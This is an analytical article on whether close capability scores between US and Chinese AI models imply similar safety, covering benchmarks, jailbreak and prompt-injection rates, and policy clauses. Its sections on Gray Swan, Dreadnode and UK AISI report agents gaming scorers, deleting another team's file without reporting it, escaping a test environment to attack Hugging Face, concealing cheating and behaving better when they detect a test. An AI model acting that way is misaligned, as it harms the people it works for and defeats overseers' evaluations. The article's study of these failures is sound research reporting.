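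Others cited the same assessment as a warning, including the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026), who quoted its finding about K3's safeguards in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August. Khanna and Lutnick each picked a true result, but a reader who saw only Lutnick's post would not have learned that K3 attempted the attacks it was asked to make.

### GLM-5.3 and later tests

The next parity claim had stronger evidence. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but delayed releasing its weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' headline was "A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U ..." (2026).

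Anthropic's tests partly supported this. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters report, says GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Unlike Semgrep's June test, these tests included Mythos and measured how well models built exploits. They are much better evidence of near-parity, though only on that task and with a model Anthropic had first announced in April.

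CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 roughly four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a Chinese model could be close to Mythos Preview and still behind newer American models.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safety controls in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own restrictions work. But the security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that the model's abilities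 could also help defenders.

Irregular's tests of longer attacks suggest a larger gap than Anthropic's tests do. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment. The scenarios were not identical, so the two success rates don't give an exact gap, but the choice of scenarios alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

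However, GLM-5.3 had done worse than GLM-5.2 on Semgrep's test of missing permission checks. Many of the June headlines in effect judged hacking ability by that one type of bug, and by that measure Z.ai's new model would have looked like a step backwards.

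## Models with close scores and different safety behaviour

The dispute over GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 was mostly about what each model could do in an attack. Anyone choosing a model also needs to know whether it helps with harmful requests, whether an outsider can hijack it while it works, and whether it fakes its results.

The usual capability scores reveal little about differences in safety behaviour. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine tests in the current Intelligence Index, and none of them is mainly a safety test. Arena's votes may reward flattery, which safety testers count as a fault. These gaps would hardly matter if safety improved in step with capability, because two models with equal scores would then be about equally safe.

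### Three pairs of models

The table shows three pairs of models with close results on some measure of capability, with safety results from about the same time.

| Date (2026) | Models | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,631 and 1,618 points on Arena's frontend coding board | Both models' safeguards held |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | Level on Arena's text board | Sol's safeguards held; K3's did not stop it from attempting exploits |
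| August | Mythos and GLM-5.3 | Working exploits in 14% and 12% of attempts | Simple bypass techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards, but worked on GLM-5.3 in 64–100% of tests |

The research group FAR.AI gave four models the same safeguard test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and Sol held and that those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Fable 5 and Sol were therefore close on both capability and safeguards. In the other two pairs, the models had similar capability but very different safeguards.

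The comparison between Sol and K3 is rough, because FAR.AI tried to break Sol's safeguards, whereas the British and American institutes gave K3 hacking tasks and checked whether it attempted them. FAR.AI did not test K3, which would probably have done badly on its test too. Mythos and GLM-5.3 were close on only one kind of task, and Anthropic, which makes Mythos, ran the tests. The Claude models that resisted the bypass techniques may not have included Mythos itself.

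These three pairs show that close capability scores do not guarantee similar safety. They are not a reliable basis for estimating how often models with close scores differ in safety, because the sample is small and not random.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) made a larger comparison possible on 1 December 2026 by plotting the company's new Safety Index against its Intelligence Index. The Safety Index combines five evaluations of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones on the same subjects. The score is a weighted average of the two rates, with more weight on refusing harmful requests.

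Suppose harmful requests, which a model should refuse, made up two-thirds of the score, and harmless requests, which it should answer, made up the rest (an invented split). A model that refused everything would score 67, and one that answered everything would score 33. A model that handled 90% of each kind correctly would score 90. If the test left out the harmless requests, the model that refused everything would come first.

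The first version of the Safety Index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. Two models with equal scores could therefore handle a customer's personal data differently.

Artificial Analysis also tests open-weight and closed models under different conditions. It accesses closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models itself without a separate filter for dangerous requests. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined attacker could get, but it may understate the safety of an open-weight model that a bank plans to run behind its own filters.

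### How Gray Swan counts cheating

Safety involves more than refusals, since a model that refuses every dangerous request may still cheat on ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan published results on this kind of behaviour on the same day that Artificial Analysis launched its index. One of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

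An agent in this test cheats if it tampers with the program that scores it, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

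Gray Swan built 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
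| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In Gray Swan's test, the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Arena's text board of 22 November, but the Gemini 4 models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, at least ten times the rate of GPT-6.2 Astra. A reader who picked a model by its Arena rank would have missed this difference.

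A model's developer doesn't reliably predict how often it cheats, either. Cheating rates for Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its Opus 5.5. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) noted that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but the closed models Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did even worse.

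Each of the 25 scenarios accounts for 4 percentage points of the score. A score of 4.1% could mean that a model cheated in nearly every run of one scenario and almost never in the rest, or that it cheated about once in 25 runs in every scenario. In the first case, a buyer could avoid the problem by not using the model for one kind of job, but in the second, the buyer would have to watch the model all the time. Gray Swan publishes data for each environment, so buyers can look for these patterns.

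The small number of scenarios also makes the scores imprecise. For Opus 5.5, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% lies just outside it, but Neon's score is uncertain too. If Neon's margin of error is at least as wide as Opus 5.5's, the margin on the 3.9-point gap between them is at least 4.7 points. So the test doesn't show that Opus 5.5 cheats less than Neon. Grok 4.7's score differs from both by far too much to be noise.

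Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts. The test items are private, as with CAISI's PortBench, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the scenarios are fair.

### The order changes from one safety test to another

An overall claim that one model is safer than another can leave out as much as an overall claim about capability. Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection measures whether an agent follows hostile instructions hidden in something it reads, such as a web page or an email. Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting such instructions, although their results on cheating were middling.

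The weakest model Faisal mentions is Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with successful attacks in "94.3% of 15 attempts". Since 94.3% of 15 is not a whole number, the figure is probably the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, that corresponds to about 17% per attempt. A headline that used 94.3% would give a very different impression from one that used 17%.

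Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to break a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time for Gemini 4 Neon. Over 15 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 19% for Astra and 59% for Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so the true figures may be higher.

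An earlier test ranked OpenAI and Anthropic in the opposite order on cheating. In July 2026, UK AISI published results for five of their models on cybersecurity tasks. It counted a run as an attempt to cheat if the model went beyond the task or broke the rules of the test to reach its goal. According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, the rates were:

- 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs)
- 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol (60 runs)
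- 11.4% for GPT-5.5 (54 runs)
- 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7
- 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview

If the runs were independent, the 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would be about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The gaps among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance. The models in this test were older than those in Gray Swan's table and had different tasks, so the two tests don't contradict each other. But they give little support to a general claim that either company's models cheat less.

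Serious incidents can still happen when cheating rates are low. A company that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 jobs like Gray Swan's could expect about 80 cases of cheating. In July, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A month later, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions online during a British evaluation.

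### DeepSeek's models in 2025

DeepSeek is the clearest early example of close capability and very different safety. In February 2025, its R1 model was only slightly behind the best American model on Arena. In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models, of which R1-0528, an updated version of R1, was the most secure.

One of the two weaknesses CAISI measured was compliance with openly malicious requests. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

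The other was agent hijacking, which Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection measures. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details.

CAISI is an American agency with an interest in the outcome, and the American reference models were newer than R1. Neither fact is likely to explain the difference between 8% and 94%. But the result concerned particular models from 2025, and it would be a mistake to apply the same numbers to DeepSeek's current models.

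Newer results, including those for K3 and GLM-5.3 in 2026, suggest that weak safeguards remain common in open-weight models. American models have this problem as well as Chinese ones. Nemotron, which did so badly on prompt injection, comes from an American company. FAR.AI tested four models, all from the United States, and two failed.

### When a capability score does predict safety

There is also evidence that capability and safety scores rise together. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues measured how closely common safety benchmarks followed general capability. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's results on ordinary capability tests into one score, weighting the tests to account for most of the differences between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. A correlation near 1 means the benchmark ranks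 models in almost the same order as the capability score.

Many of the correlations were high. More capable models did better on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and on tests that ask which action is ethical. This makes sense, because answering such questions takes knowledge and reading comprehension. A developer that had only made a more capable model could present its higher score as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to.

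One of the paper's examples concerns confidence. The Brier score measures how good a model's stated probabilities are. For each question it takes the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), then averages these squares, so lower is better. Suppose one model always claims to be 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, while another claims to be 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Both report their own reliability perfectly. But their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24:

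0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

The first model scores better only because it answers more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score followed capability closely, while calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy directly, did not.

Capability was also a poor predictor of resistance to jailbreaks. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, capability had a strong negative relationship with safety scores, because more capable models also know more about dangerous subjects.

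A capability score is a reasonable guide to whether a model knows the facts, understands what a rule requires and can pick the ethical answer in an exam, and to how much harm it could help with. It is a poor guide to whether the model will refuse harmful requests or follow the rules when a shortcut is available. For example, an agent that deletes another team's file may well be able to correctly answer an exam question about whether that is acceptable.

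Even a strong correlation between capability and safety is weak evidence that two models with close capability scores are equally safe. Suppose the correlation across all models were 0.8 and both measures followed a bell curve. Two randomly chosen models would differ in safety by 1.13 standard deviations on average. Two models with exactly the same capability would still differ by 0.68, only 40% less.

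Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024, mostly chatbots rather than agents that work unsupervised for hours. In Gray Swan's results, newer models often cheat less than older ones from the same company, with Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and Opus 5 at 14.1%. Developers also change their safety training between releases, so greater capability may not be the reason. UK AISI thinks that a model's tendency to cheat depends largely on how its developer trained it, not just on how capable it is. Its figures support this a little, since the three successive OpenAI models show no clear trend.

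Anthropic reported in August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious kinds of misbehaviour. If that holds generally, a high cheating rate is a warning sign for more serious misbehaviour as well as unreliable work.

### When cheating raises the capability score

Cheating can also distort capability scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes, the average was 26.1%. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the rate of solutions without cheating.

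Two models could therefore tie on a leaderboard for different reasons. Suppose each passes 40 tasks out of 100, but one solves all 40 honestly and the other passes by cheating on 15 of them. Anyone who reads the records will find 40 real solutions for the first model and 25 for the second. For a buyer who needs the work done, the second model is less capable and less trustworthy.

The strictest instructions against cheating, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the models' overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tests by cheating, and a stricter instruction made four models more likely to cheat.

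These rates are much higher than earlier audits found. Kouremetis cites a US government review that found cheating in 0.3% of the records of one hacking benchmark, and another study that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and tasks, so 37.1% shouldn't be applied to every capability test. UK AISI checks its runs by hand to keep cheating out of its published capability results, a protection that leaderboards lack if they only check final answers.

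Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models in UK AISI's test would not admit to cheating. Examining their written reasoning didn't catch every case either.

### Models that recognize a test

A safety test is useful only if a model behaves the same way outside it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude models were known to cheat and added one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

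If Fable 5.2 behaves this way when it works out for itself that it is in a test, its measured cheating rate depends on how realistic the test is. On a task like this one, the same model would have a measured rate of 7% if it always recognized the test, about 20% if it recognized it half the time, and 34% if it never did.

The author calls these results very tentative because the work took only a couple of days. Telling a model about a test is also not the same as the model noticing one. But another of the author's findings is consistent with these results. In a set of environments built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan scored both at 4.1%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak scoring system. The author suspects that Fable 5.2 has improved mainly in situations that look like traps,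 and otherwise takes shortcuts about as often as Opus 5.5.

Chinese models have also begun to recognize tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. While working through one scenario, V4 Pro wrote that the scenario was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models do.

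This adds to the problem that Ren and colleagues described. A more capable model is probably better at spotting a test, so its safety score could improve even if its behaviour in ordinary use did not. Test-spotting also complicates comparisons between countries. If Chinese models used to behave the same way whether or not they were being tested, their older scores may have reflected their ordinary behaviour more accurately than the newer ones do, and part of any apparent improvement since then may not be real.

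### Missing results

For many models, there is no published safety result to compare. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters story on the count, gives these figures:

- 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model.
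- 9 of them (1.1% of all releases) had one at or before launch.
- 813 had no safety disclosure that the researchers could find.

That leaves 13 releases with some kind of disclosure but no result that the researchers could match to the model.

The companies may have tested the other models privately, since Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 showed that at least some private testing happens. The count measures what outsiders can check, and a model without a published result may be safe or unsafe.

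The 3.6% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, and a similar count of American releases might also give a low figure if it included every small or specialized model since 2021. American developers publish long safety reports for their main models, but that is a different measure. A more useful comparison would check whether each company's most capable model from each year, in both countries, had a safety result available on the day of release.

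Results from governments could fill some of the gaps. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had started to build their own safety benchmark. It is meant to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These problems overlap only slightly with the harms in Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, so a Chinese model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

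## Laws, company rules and policy advice that depend on comparing models

When a new model has no published safety results, people tend to judge it by comparison with models they already know. Some laws and company policies also rely on comparison, making what a developer may do depend on whether another model is at least as capable or as safe. Wrongly judging two models equal could then let a developer drop a safeguard or export a powerful model without a licence.

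### Four comparison clauses

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of export controls, in January 2025. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. Each stronger open-weight release could therefore have exempted more closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

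"Less powerful" could refer to training compute or to capability. An official can check training compute against a developer's records, but it only roughly indicates what a model can do. Capability matters more for security, but which model is more capable depends on the test. In July 2026, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 at frontend coding but was far behind the leading American models at building exploits. If the rule had still been in force, an official who relied on the coding result could have let an American company export a model much better at hacking than any freely available model.

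The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, a developer doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to that risk. The developer must know the reference model well, which in practice mostly limits the choice to its own earlier models or open-weight ones. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, beyond a negligible margin of error, and there must be no known difference between the models that would make the new one riskier.

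This is much better than the usual parity claim because it concerns a single risk and doesn't let a low score on one test make up for a high score on another. Its main weakness is that small tests can miss real differences. Suppose a new model's true success rate on a certain kind of dangerous task is 55% and the reference model's is 45%. On a 40-task test, the new model would still score no higher than the reference about one time in five, by luck. If it had to score no higher on each of three such tests, and the errors were independent, the chance would fall to about one in a hundred.

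The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with high-risk capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

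The last condition should prevent a race in which two companies keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. The trigger is looser, because a capability category has a minimum and no maximum. Two models can both be "high-risk" at hacking and still differ widely in ability. GLM-5.3, for example, completed a much smaller share of simulated attacks than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did in a similar test. GLM-5.3's release would be a poor reason to relax the safeguards on Astra, even if both models were in the same category.

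A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a similar provision. It said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 revision dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. It kept a narrower promise to delay a model if Anthropic judged that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That promise would no longer apply if Anthropic decided that a rival had caught up.

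| Clause | Who decides | What a wrong verdict of equality could permit |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | The exporter first, then the Commerce Department | Exporting stronger weights without a licence |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | Releasing a riskier model without outside evaluation |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | OpenAI | Weaker safeguards on a more dangerous model |
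| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Anthropic | Going ahead with a model it would otherwise delay |

In all four cases, the company that would benefit from a verdict of equality makes the first judgement.

### The marginal-risk argument

The American clauses depend on the idea that releasing a model adds little danger if an equal one is already available. The quantity that matters is the marginal risk:

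marginal risk = expected harm if the model is released − expected harm if it is not

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere.

Restrictions also make defenders' work harder. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first used commercial American models to investigate. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it switched to a Chinese open-weight model. If an attacker can download a model that does the same job, a refusal mainly hinders people who follow the rules.

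The argument is sound when the models are equal in the relevant ability. Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Mythos at spotting missing permission checks, so withholding Mythos's help with that one type of bug would protect very little. But Anthropic restricted Mythos because it could build working attacks, and Semgrep's finding doesn't show whether the two models are equal at that.

For the marginal risk to be near zero, the new model must be no better than the existing one at any seriously harmful task, and no cheaper or easier to misuse. It can be worse. A general ranking can't establish this because it averages over tasks. Suppose the existing model solves 90% of web-design tasks and 10% of exploit tasks, and the new one solves 50% of each. Their averages are equal, but the new model builds five times as many exploits.

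Even equal scores on the harmful task itself don't quite show that a second model adds nothing, because the two models may succeed on different items. Of the 144 flaws in Semgrep's later test, GLM-5.2 found about 23 and Mythos 20. If the models found flaws independently, only about 3 would be on both lists, and someone with both models would find about 40. The real overlap is probably larger, because some flaws are easy for any model. Still, the second model would add something unless it found only flaws the first had found.

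Small differences can also add up over a series of releases. Suppose regulators let each developer exceed the best available model by up to 5 percentage points on a test of exploits because they consider that difference negligible. After six releases, the best available model could score 30 points higher than the original one, even though every developer had followed the rule. A fixed ceiling on scores would prevent this.

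The risk a new model adds also depends on how easily people can use it. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which lets it run code and act by itself. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face also argued that safety increasingly depends on the whole system. If the existing model needs weeks of expert work before it can attack anything and the new one comes with a ready-made agent, releasing the new one adds real risk even if both have the same benchmark scores.

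Finally, the existing model must be available now. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models take four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking. If that is right, holding a closed model back still gives defenders that long to find and fix flaws.

### CNAS's "Red Lines"

In *Red Lines* (2026), a prominent policy report on Chinese AI from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Daniel Remler tries to avoid comparisons altogether. He argues that the United States should ask what Chinese models can do and worry less about how far behind they are. He thinks a focus on who is ahead makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

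This is a good argument, because a model that can shut down a hospital's network is dangerous whether it is the best in the world or the tenth best. But independent evaluations of Chinese models are scarce, so Remler uses American models as reference points, and much of the report's evidence is still comparative.

Two of the main benchmarks test software work. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests complicated repairs, the leading Chinese models solved about 50% of tasks, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than 55%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models work through a command line, Opus 4.6 scored 65%, Zhipu's GLM-5 56.2%, GPT-5.2 54% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 50.8%. Someone could use the Terminal-Bench scores to argue that a Chinese model had overtaken OpenAI's, or that the best American model was about 9 points ahead of the best Chinese one.

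Remler concludes from these scores that Chinese models are good enough for the Chinese military to use selectively in intelligence analysis and planning. Remler may be right, and also cites procurement records which suggest that parts of the military are already trying this. But neither benchmark includes those tasks. A test needs to resemble the intended use, whether the goal is to compare two models or to decide if one is good enough.

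The hacking evidence comes from CyBench, a set of professional-level challenges, and the report charts it in two ways. One chart, titled "A Widening Cyber Gap", shows each country's record score over time. The other plots individual models against rough danger thresholds, such as the ability to carry out multi-step attacks. The first chart could reassure a reader even though the second shows Chinese models getting more dangerous.

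The scores are hard to compare, a problem partly disclosed in the notes to the charts. Some come from a standard testing program that allows 30 interactions. Others come from reports by Anthropic and xAI, which used their own programs on subsets of 35 to 40 tasks. A better program raises a model's score on the same tasks, so part of the gap may come from differences between the programs. With 40 tasks, a score near 50% also has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The report had no data for several of the newest Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.

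Remler expected Chinese models to match a mid-level human operator sometime in 2026. This forecast has been fairly accurate. In July, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, and GLM-5.3 did better in August.

The report also contains a claim of equal capability that its own evidence contradicts. Remler writes that DeepSeek-R1 refuses harmful hacking requests less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5, "despite matching their technical capabilities". R1 came out in January 2025, ten months before Opus 4.5. According to the report's discussion of CyBench, R1 needs human guidance for complex exploits, while GPT-5 can do some nontrivial tasks by itself, and Opus 4.5 later set a new American record on the same test. The finding about refusals is worrying on its own, but the claim of equal skill would lead a reader to conclude that R1 gives attackers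 everything Opus 4.5 could, with fewer refusals.

The biology evidence is closer to the absolute standard that Remler wants, because it can be interpreted without comparing the model to an American one. On the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6%, while the human average was 22.6%. But answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it, and Remler considers it unclear how such abilities translate into misuse.

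A safety finding for one version of a model doesn't necessarily hold for the next. On one set of harmful biology questions, the refusal rate of Tencent's Hunyuan models fell from 98% to 6% in later releases, and the rate for ByteDance's Doubao models fell from 96% to 7%. Remler links the drop to the switch to reasoning models and reports that the rates recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the drop.

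### A lag of 3 to 12 months

The report reached Chinese readers in September through a summary and partial translation on the business site Huxiu. The summary gives CNAS's estimate of the Chinese lag as 3 to 12 months, a range wide enough to include nearly every estimate from 2026, including CAISI's 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's results imply that the American frontier had been rising by about 54 points a month on its scale. At that rate, a 3-month lead gives a model about 2.5 times the odds of solving a given task, and a 12-month lead gives it about 42 times the odds.

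The translation also made the Chinese models look closer to the American ones than the original did. After the Terminal-Bench scores, it adds that the gap is gradually shrinking, although the original only lists the scores at that point. The biology section has a bigger change. Remler wrote that Chinese systems were "increasingly useful for relevant tasks". The Chinese version, still in the author's voice, says that "we" believe China's systems may rival America's in abilities related to biological weapons, which the original doesn't claim. An introduction advises readers to approach the report critically, as an American view, but that wouldn't help them spot a sentence the translation had added.

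### Assessments within 72 hours

The first of Remler's six recommendations is that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each Chinese advanced AI system within 72 hours of its release. The department had published three at the time, and Remler complained that they came weeks or months late. That was true of the first two, but CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro took only about a week.

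Kimi K3 shows why fast assessment matters and why it is difficult. Within a day of the model's release on 16 July, David Sacks was drawing conclusions about policy from its coding rank. An assessment within 72 hours would have come out by 19 July, too late for the first headlines but before the next trading day. The British and American institutes took seven days to produce a preliminary assessment that covered only hacking.

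A shorter deadline could also make the models look more equal than they are. The easiest tests to run quickly are public question sets with automatic scoring, and on those V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6. Much of the difference came from longer agent tasks, which take more time to set up and run. CAISI could reduce this problem by keeping a fixed set of difficult tests ready and labelling the first report as preliminary. Remler also proposes twice-yearly reports on the whole Chinese AI industry, which would be a better place for careful comparisons.

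### What officials hear

Members of Congress have received a more cautious estimate than newspaper readers did. On 16 April 2026, the researcher Kyle Chan wrote in testimony for a hearing of the House committee on competition with China that China's top models lagged American ones by "several months or more". That same week, Caixin Global reported near-parity, based on the AI Index's 2.7% figure. Both statements can be true, because a gap of several months can amount to only a few dozen rating points on Arena. But a legislator who heard only one would have a very different picture of the gap depending on which it was.

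Chan also questioned the purpose of the comparison. He wrote that China's policymakers mainly want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, health care, research and government services. If so, a lag in China's best model matters less to them than whether a good enough model is widely used, which no leaderboard measures.

By July some writers were making stronger claims. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the release of K3 and a new Alibaba model had seemingly cut the American lead "from months to weeks". The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, on 22 July, one day before the British and American hacking assessment. Artificial Analysis's index gives some support for "weeks", but K3 was about five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chow also quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise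 Institute, who doubted that anybody "truly knows what's going on".

Chow listed three decisions that Washington faced: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to use American AI. An estimate of how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones is most relevant to the first. For the second, officials need to know how safe the Chinese models are. For the third, price and availability probably matter more than the lag.

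### One gap, opposite policies

People use both a wide gap and a narrow one to argue for and against the same policies:

| Reading of the gap | In favour of controls or regulation | Against them |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | Chip controls are working and should stay | America is ahead, so light regulation is working |
| Narrow | The lead needs more protection | Restrictions hurt American companies without stopping anyone else |

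Remler writes that export controls have limited Chinese firms' ability to train and run models, as intended. He quotes Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie saying that the gap with the United States may actually be widening. He also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that, without exports of advanced chips to China, the United States has more than ten times China's computing capacity.

After the assessment of K3, Sacks used the same reading to argue against regulation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already stretched that assessment into a claim about AI in general. An August commentary from CNAS (2026) gives reasons for more protection even if the gap is narrow: Chinese developers smuggle American chips, rent them in overseas data centres and train on the outputs of American models. Stoica's argument belongs in the lower right.

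The effect of export controls is the difference between the gap with them and the gap without them, so the size of the current gap can't show whether they work. Suppose Chinese models are 8 months behind. The controls have gained the United States 6 months if the gap would otherwise have been 2 months, and nothing if it would have been 8 months anyway. CAISI's tests and the AI Index measure only the gap with controls in place. Remler comes close to conceding this limitation when he calls model capabilities a proxy for the combined effect of American controls and China's efforts to get around them.

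A trend alone also doesn't show whether the chip controls work. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented the eight-month lag that CAISI reported as lost ground for China. A growing lag could mean that the controls have started to work, but it could also mean that American companies have found better training methods. Telling these apart would require comparing developers with different access to chips, or looking at what they did when their access changed.

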